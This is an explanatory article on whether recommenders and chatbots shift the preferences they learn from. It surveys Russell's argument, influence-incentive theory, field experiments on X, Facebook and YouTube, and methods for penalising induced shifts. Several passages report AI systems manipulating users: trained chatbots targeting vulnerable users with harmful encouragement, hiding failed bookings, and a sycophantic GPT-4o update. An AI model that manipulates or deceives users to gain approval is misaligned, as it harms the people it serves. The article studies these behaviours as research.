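# Preference change and AI systems that shape the preferences they learn

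## Why might a system that learns preferences also change them?

Preference change is a shift in what a person likes, wants or ranks higher. Economists and philosophers studied it long before recommendation algorithms, asking questions such as how someone should plan for a future self who will want different things. It became a topic in artificial intelligence because many widely used systems learn what people want from their behavior, then choose much of what those people see next. Such a system can score better by learning a person's preferences more accurately, or by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

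Formal models treat a preference as a function that gives each outcome a score. A stated preference is one that a person reports, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person does. The two often differ. For example, someone may say in a survey that they want more long articles but then click on celebrity news. A recommender chooses which items to show a user, usually based on that user's past behaviour, so it works mostly from revealed preferences. Companies tend to train recommenders to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks or viewing time.

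The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward function assigns the scores that training is meant to maximise. A policy is the rule for picking the next action based on what the system has observed. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps that count in that choice. A myopic system has a horizon of one, so for a myopic recommender only the next click matters.

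### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Human Compatible* (2019). It concerns the algorithms that select posts on social media, and in compressed form it runs like this:

1. The algorithm earns reward when users click.
2. Predictable users yield more clicks, because the algorithm can more reliably find something they will click on.
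3. People with more extreme political views are more predictable.
4. So an algorithm that maximises its reward will learn to change its users, and in politics it will make them more extreme.

Russell also connected this mechanism with the resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies. The argument can be sound even if this far larger claim is false.

The premise that the system is rewarded for clicks is reasonably well supported. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) note in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that designers typically base the reward on observable engagement such as clicks or likes. The premise that more predictable users bring more clicks is weaker, since a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable and earns the system no reward. It holds only if users are predictable because they reliably click on some kind of item, and the catalogue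 has plenty of that kind. Whether extreme views make people's clicks easier to predict is an empirical question, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. If bargain hunters turned out to click most reliably, the same pressure would turn users into bargain hunters.

The argument depends mostly on its final step, which needs several assumptions that the premises do not supply. One is that recommendations can change preferences, rather than just show people things they would have liked anyway. Another is that users won't counteract this influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their original opinions, and derives conditions under which the recommender eventually has no direct effect on those opinions. These users consume less content as a result, but under some conditions they still prefer this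 outcome. Because this is a mathematical model, it shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it does.

To learn to change preferences, the system must also get credit for clicks that arrive later. Traditional recommenders predict only the immediate response. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders over a whole session of use, describes growing interest in maximising cumulative reward, but says companies hesitate because switching from existing systems is costly and risky. Finally, the gain from shifting somebody's taste has to be big enough for the system to learn from. This is difficult because tastes shift slowly and the data are noisy, while showing people what they already like earns clicks immediately.

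A system can change its users' preferences without anyone intending it. Training keeps whatever adjustments raise the score, including any that work by changing the user. YouTube's engineers probably did not mean to radicalise anyone, according to a 2020 Quanta Magazine article on Russell's work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an objective as carrying an influence incentive if every best policy for it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing. This definition doesn't mention motives, and it covers side effects. If a system were rewarded only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift the user's tastes, its objective would carry an influence incentive.

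### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imaginary user, Bob. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, but he remains one only while the system keeps showing it. Initially, Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and inaction at −100. The inaction scores appear in the paper's appendix.

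If Bob scores each step by his preferences at that moment, constant exposure totals −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps, and constant inaction totals 10H.

| Horizon (steps) | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. But at the outset, Bob would have wanted the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

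The sum gives equal weight to points from the original Bob and converted Bob, as a recommender that maximises accumulated clicks would, since it counts each click when it arrives, however the user has changed by then. This equal weighting is open to an obvious objection, and Carroll and colleagues doubt it too. The numbers are also arbitrary, but changing them mostly moves the threshold. If Bob's initial aversion were −1,000, influence would start to produce a higher total at thirteen steps. One could argue that his aversion should grow with the time he stands to spend as a conspiracy theorist, and so always outweigh the gain. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then inflate his own scores in return, and the two could keep raising them indefinitely.

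Theorem 1 gives the general result for a finite world without chance, in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and a particular action switches them permanently. Suppose that after the switch the system can achieve a long-run average score per step that is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best it could average without ever switching. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises the total score makes the switch. As in Bob's table, reaching the new preferences lowers the total by a fixed amount, while the advantage accumulates with each step. (The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he can revert.) The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be, and it concerns the best policy, which an actual learning algorithm may never find.

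### What the horizon changes

For these reasons, short horizons seem safe, so some researchers have recommended myopic systems. Others have given examples in which even a one-step system has an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by distinguishing three effects of changing the horizon.

The length of the training horizon affects which kinds of influence are possible. If persuading someone takes ten steps, a system trained in five-step episodes cannot do it or discover that it works. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible without ruling any out.

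With a longer horizon, the system can also gain more from influencing someone than it loses. For example, it can convert Bob in a single step, but with a horizon of only one or two steps, it loses by doing so.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon can overlook losses that its influence causes later. Suppose a user trusts a news feed. A misleading headline gets a better immediate response than an ordinary story, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the feed and less responsive to everything in it. A myopic system doesn't account for that later drop, so it serves the clickbait, whereas a system that plans further ahead would predict the drop and avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that the approach worked.

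A myopic recommender can change its users for the worse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the related example of a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment. It may serve more and more short, fast, stimulating content and gradually wear down people's patience for anything longer. The objective doesn't reward this loss of patience, which would be a by-product. The example is a plausible story rather than a measured effect.

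Lengthening the horizon is not a general solution either. Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical in which a longer horizon eliminates clickbait but might make habit-forming strategies worthwhile, since those take many steps to produce a reward. They also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, which rules out any universally safe horizon.

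It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on viewing time for the whole session. This is formally a one-step choice, but the prediction depends on what the user and the recommender do afterwards, and each time engineers retrain the predictor on new data, the choices improve with respect to the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that a long-horizon learner would have found. The system's effective horizon is then the longest period that any of its metrics covers. Real platforms also have changing users and extra filtering steps, and nobody had yet studied how much these weaken the effect.

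### Do learning algorithms find these strategies?

Three simulation studies from the early 2020s examined that question. Their learners are small by present standards, and the studies are now of interest for the mechanisms they revealed.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users but does not remove it, and a seemingly harmless change elsewhere in the training process can expose it.

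Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next step, so constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection averages −½. Cooperation represents investing in making a user more profitable. A myopic learner, trained to maximize only the present step's reward, should defect, and the ordinary myopic learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the loop copied them, and in large populations cooperation often took over.

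The incentive can also appear without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before, and the algorithm credited the current action with the benefit of the earlier one.

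They then built a toy news service, in which seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the top story suited them. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, predictions became accurate sooner with the outer loop, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests moved further. When they compared learners of equal accuracy, the extra drift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy; below that, there was less drift with the outer loop than with ordinary training. The simulation assumed that interests drift, so the finding is about how a training method amplifies that drift. They also tested a remedy that rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none benefits later from the changes it made earlier. This largely worked in the small tests but failed in the news service.

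In a study first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that could plan ahead. Their Q-learning system made 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a point for each click. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The system could change preferences in only one way. Showing partisans content from the opposing side strengthened their preference for their own side's content, a much simplified version of an effect that researchers have observed on social media.

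The recommender learned to make partisan users click more often on content from their own side by first showing them content from the other side. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing responses, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing items, which the user seldom clicked, and the second half showing left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist content to the centrist user, whom this tactic did not affect. The same phases appeared with new users who were not part of training.

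The gain was small, however. A simple comparison policy that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with the best-performing source, did about as well. A rough calculation suggests why. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing items will click on about 12 of 30. If the system spends half the session driving that user up to the simulation's ceiling of 75 per cent, it gets one or two clicks from the first half and about 11 from the second. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the small gain makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy although a milder one was nearly as good. The small gain also fits the doubt about Russell's final step, because an advantage this small might be impossible to learn from real, noisy users.

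Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that was already safety-trained, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, concealing that a booking had failed, leaving out the drawbacks of a dangerous choice and agreeing with extreme opinions, and it learned to do all four within a few rounds.

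Most real people would presumably not reward a counsellor for encouraging self-destructive habits. So for the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues had only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest gave sensible ratings. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from hints in their background descriptions, and it responded harmfully to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not present these users as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the behaviour, as the model scored the same on them as before training.

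Mixing safety data into the training material did little to reduce the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the material. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

Much of this exploits what users already wanted or could not see, rather than changing their preferences. The conversations about risky decisions come closest to changing them. The users began undecided, and the chatbot learned to push them towards the harmful option because users who took it later gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and they ran no tests with real users, citing cost and ethics. The harm they found came from systems that looked only one or two steps ahead. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable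 and the behaviour got no worse, so the slow influence that Theorem 1 describes went largely untested.

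## Have recommenders and chatbots been shown to change what people want?

One objection to Russell's argument is that although a capable enough algorithm would change its users, today's algorithms probably don't, because the gain from doing so should be hard to distinguish from noise and small compared with the gain from serving existing tastes. Clicks can also rise because a recommender introduces a viewer to a channel and the viewer comes back for each new video. The only difference is that the viewer now knows the channel exists, whereas Russell's argument requires people to want something different even when their information is unchanged.

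Answering the objection takes evidence for three claims. The exposure claim is that what a system shows or tells people changes them. The reward claim is that the changed people click more, stay longer or become easier to predict. The selection claim is that training selected the system's behaviour because of those effects. Most experiments on real people test only the exposure claim. Some measure opinions about policies and politicians, and others measure values, meaning general aims such as success or tradition. Very few measure tastes, although recommenders deal mostly with tastes.

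### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. This looks like good evidence against the exposure claim, at least for opinions. But the users had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could not detect any earlier effects that persisted after the switch.

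*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Of the 4,965 active US users who completed the study, about three quarters had been using X's algorithmic feed and the rest its chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, paid them to stay on it, and then asked them about politics. Users whose feed didn't change served as the comparison.

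| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off was. The individual estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval for policy priorities of 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events gives a firmer result, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither switch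 changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who had just been switched to the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these activists' posts still appear after someone turns the algorithm off. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

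On this account, the null result from Meta's platforms could mean either that the algorithm never affected users' attitudes, or that it had affected them earlier through connections that users kept after it was removed. The X experiment also found no effect when it removed the algorithm, but it did find one when it added the algorithm. This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's opinions, which would take an experiment that switches it on.

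The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

The X study provides the best evidence here that a deployed commercial algorithm changes people, though it mostly changed their opinions. The question on policy priorities comes closest to measuring a preference in the formal sense, because participants ranked the issues. Following an account is a revealed preference, but nobody can follow an activist they have never come across, so some participants may have followed new accounts because they had just discovered them, like the viewer who discovers a channel.

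The study also doesn't show that changing people's preferences increased engagement. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on, but posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. More appealing posts would keep people on X longer even if their preferences didn't change.

### What YouTube recommends and what viewers come to think

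YouTube has been the standard example of an algorithm that radicalises its users. To test this, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of them, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. For some participants, three of the four recommendations were on the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest the four were evenly split.

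The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. Picking at random would have produced about the same gap, because the slanted recommendations included fewer liberal videos. A log of the clicks would still look like a record of changing tastes.

Opinions on the two policies barely moved. The slant had a detectable effect in only two comparisons, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first video, which participants did not choose, did move the opinions of moderates, so the measure could detect larger shifts. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people fixed sequences of videos, some of them increasingly extreme, and again found no substantial polarisation.

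These results are evidence against the claim that exposure quickly changes opinions, at least on two familiar political issues. They can't show whether opinions change over months, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Seven weeks of X and 23 minutes of video are different enough treatments that the two findings don't conflict.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied what YouTube recommends by using automated accounts. Each account replayed 60 videos from a real person's viewing history so that YouTube would treat it as that person. One account then continued with the videos the person watched next, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule, such as always taking the top one. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than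 the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although some lingered on the homepage.

This is evidence that YouTube hasn't led people step by step to more extreme material, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. It doesn't test the exposure claim, because a bot has no opinions or tastes to change. The method also assumes, though this is disputed, that past recommendations haven't shaped users' preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the difference between what the person watched and what the recommendations would have supplied. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, their later choices would still count as their own preference, and the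 recommender would look like a moderating influence.

### Moral judgments and values after a chat

Unlike a list of recommended videos, a chatbot can argue with the user. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgment, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

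Ratings moved in the intended direction and stayed there. For scenarios that people had judged harshly, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and was 6.8 two weeks later. For those they had judged mildly, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to that figure. Ratings did not change after neutral chats. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the persuasion. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently.

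The ratings might have shifted without the chatbot's influence, because high ratings tend to drift down and low ones up when people answer the same question again, and the chatbot pushed in those same directions. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on this because their average started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. If they are right, the study supports the exposure claim for moral judgments of particular cases when a chatbot is instructed to persuade.

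In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that were told to help people think and never to recommend anything. They had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants first talked it over for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

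The conversations shifted people towards personal values, such as success and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with reading the summary, the shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and similar for all three chatbots. Most of it came from people giving more weight to achievement and status, and they did not report caring much less about others in absolute terms. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent thinking.

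Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values from the values most on their mind during a decision, and they found a change in the latter. That change could still matter to someone who decides about the job right after the chat. The follow-up in the moral-judgment study may partly explain its longer-lasting effect. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same scenarios again, and people could have remembered their revised verdicts. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma each time, so any effect had to carry over to a new case.

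Neither experiment covers ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really the user's own, or with actions that did not fit the user's values. Severe risks of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent. Milder cases were much more frequent in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

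Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no case of distorted value judgments, the category closest to a change in what people want.

These rates can't settle the exposure claim. A single transcript doesn't show what a person valued beforehand, and there is no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot. People whose values had changed might not notice, or might never come back to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound. But someone whose conspiracy theory is confirmed by a chatbot may have believed it just as firmly before the conversation.

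### A changed answer or a changed preference?

Most of these studies rely on what people report, and a report can change while the preference behind it stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this effect in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour.) Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game with fixed scoring, in which each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned fifty. The vehicle might score more points in one clip but make better decisions on the way to the goal in the other, so the choice depended on whether a person added up the points or judged the decisions.

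The researchers could push people towards either way of choosing. Showing people the relevant totals and training them in one method both worked, while rewording the question worked only in some cases. People's stated preferences between the clips changed even though the values of a coin and the goal stayed the same.

A questionnaire after a chat could pick up the same kind of change. Someone who has just heard excuses for the manager may use the word "immoral" more strictly afterwards without thinking any better of favouritism. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, which removes a general tendency to give higher or lower scores but not the effect of having just spent ten minutes discussing careers. The new follows on X are harder to dismiss as a change in reporting, because the researchers collected them directly from people's accounts. However, people may only have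 learned whom to follow, without any change in what they want.

### Whether changing people pays

If partisan hostility keeps people scrolling, they should spend less time on a feed that makes them less hostile. Two field experiments come close to testing this. Both used browser extensions to rearrange real feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X that changed the position of posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Moving these posts down the feed narrowed the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale.

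Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 users. Most of the algorithms promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the same scale. The effect is small, but the gap has widened by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

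Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Engagement therefore did not consistently fall when users' feelings became milder, and Russell's mechanism would need a more reliable link between the two. But the posts had also changed, so we can't attribute the changes in use to the changes in feelings. The two experiments are better evidence for the exposure claim, as it applies to feelings about political groups.

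Changing what people want could benefit a chatbot more directly, because people might come to want its company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The adjustment affected how readily people said goodbye to the chatbot, a sign of attachment, if they used it for a month but not if they used it once. A single session also had no detectable effect a month later. The paper raises the concern that repeated exposure changes people's intentions to seek AI companionship, creating a cycle in which use increases demand. This comes closer to a change in wants than anything in the political experiments. If the same people then used the chatbot more, that would support the claim that changing preferences benefits the system.

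### Whether training selected for the change

Researchers chose the treatments in most of these experiments, so the results can't show what a company's training process would produce by itself. The clearest public case of training on users' reactions going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

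OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

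The episode supports part of the selection claim. Training on people's reactions, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, can favour behaviour that pleases them at their own expense, as it had in Williams and colleagues' simulations of chatbots. But OpenAI's account contains no evidence that users' preferences changed, or that training rewarded the model for changing them. People already tend to like agreement, so a model that learns to agree with them is serving their existing tastes, which is the easier route described in the objection to Russell.

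The real Claude conversations show a similar pressure. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers for training. Although it was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Training on such approval could therefore reward influence over users. However, users gave their ratings at the time of the conversation, so the ratings don't show whether they would still approve later.

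OpenAI made a similar point about its own failure. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis of horizons, it could also reward slower kinds of influence, since a person whose standards have shifted may be sincerely satisfied in the long term.

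## Can a designer predict and limit the changes before deployment?

A designer who tests a recommender on live users can detect that it changes preferences only after it has changed some users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate such changes before deployment. The designer uses records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then measures how far the predicted shift is from one the designer trusts. The designer can also train the recommender to keep that difference small.

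### From choices to preferences

In their model, a user's preferences at step t are a vector uₜ, a list of numbers, and each item is a vector x of the same length. Engagement is the dot product uₜ·x, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the first entry stands for sport and the second for politics, a pure sports fan is (1, 0) and a political video is (0, 1), so the fan's engagement with the video is 0.

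At each step the recommender shows a slate, or selection of items, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues assume a logit choice rule:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β uₜ·x)

The number β sets how predictable the user is. When two equally common items score 1 and 0, the user picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if β is 4.

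Nobody can observe preferences directly, but this rule lets a designer infer them from choices. Carroll and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on past slates and choices. Given a user's history, it outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule uses that distribution and the next slate to predict what the user will pick, and training brings these predictions closer to what users actually picked. The designer therefore doesn't need to specify how preferences change, whereas Krueger and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans had to specify this in their simulations.

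A designer can forecast the effect of an undeployed recommender by simulating it from a user's real history. The new recommender supplies a slate of items, a model of the user simulates a choice, and the designer adds both to the history as if they had happened, then repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the user's preferences would change. The old recommender may already have changed the user's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also train a network to infer the preferences the user started with from later choices. They can then simulate how those initial preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

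### Safe shifts

A designer can't judge from a forecast alone whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose a few shifts they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect. This lets them avoid defining bad shifts. The method is deliberately cautious and will also flag some harmless or welcome changes.

They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they consider very crude because people's preferences also change without a recommender. The other is the natural preference shift, meaning how preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, this would describe someone who could see and take in all the available content. No such person exists, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

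The distance between the preferences that a policy induces and the safe ones is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picked under the policy, and E is an average over chance. Suppose a recommender has turned the sports fan from (1, 0) into a politics enthusiast at (0, 1). A political video scores 1 under the shifted preference and 0 under the original, so it adds 1 to the distance from the initial preferences. Ten such videos add 10. An ordinary engagement metric would simply record ten successes.

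This formula compares how well the chosen items suit two versions of a person, rather than comparing the two versions. If the recommender converted the fan and then showed only videos about the politics of sport, at (0.7, 0.7), each video would score 0.7 under both preferences, so the distance for those steps would be zero even though the fan's taste had changed completely. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace theirs.

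The penalised objective is total engagement minus a weighted distance from each baseline. Engagement appears in both distances, so the terms combine, and apart from a scaling factor the recommender maximises

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·uₜⁿᵃᵗ)]

where u₀ is the initial preference, uₜⁿᵃᵗ is the natural one, and a and b are weights. Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1, so each item receives three equally important scores. Suppose random recommendations would have left the fan at (1, 0). A political video shown to the converted fan then earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, whereas a sports video shown to an unconverted fan earns 3. Converting the fan no longer pays. But if the fan has already changed, a sports video earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the system does better by serving the old taste than the new one. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that holds people's preferences still, and they present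 the mixture as a way of hedging between imperfect measures.

### What happened in simulation

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, so engagement ranged from 1 for an item pointing the same way as the user's preferences to −1 for one pointing the opposite way. They used 7,500 ten-step trajectories for training and another 2,500 for checking predictions.

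Users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. Users were much more predictable at 270 degrees, where β was 4, than at 80 degrees, where it was 1. A predictable user more reliably picks the best item on offer, so users near 270 degrees were worth more to the recommender. The simulation thus builds in Russell's mechanism. It also assumes that preferences can change. Users expected future slates to resemble the current one, and they tended to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy. With random recommendations, they drifted towards 80 degrees, away from the region where users were worth most to the recommender.

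Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on these users and scored them using the users' true preferences. The table gives totals over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
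| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had an incentive to change its users, and it earned the most engagement. It drove users into one small region of the circle, where they picked items that their original selves would have valued at about zero on average. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences closer to both baselines.

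The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. Many companies would find that hard to accept, especially since the plain myopic recommender got more engagement than the penalised long-horizon one. The penalised myopic recommender looks like a better choice because it beat the plain myopic one on every measure in the table, although Carroll and colleagues describe its effect on preferences as somewhat arbitrary.

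The sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because training had maximised that sum. The two unpenalised recommenders are a fairer test of the metric. Neither was trained on the sum, and the one that shifted users' preferences further still scored worse on it.

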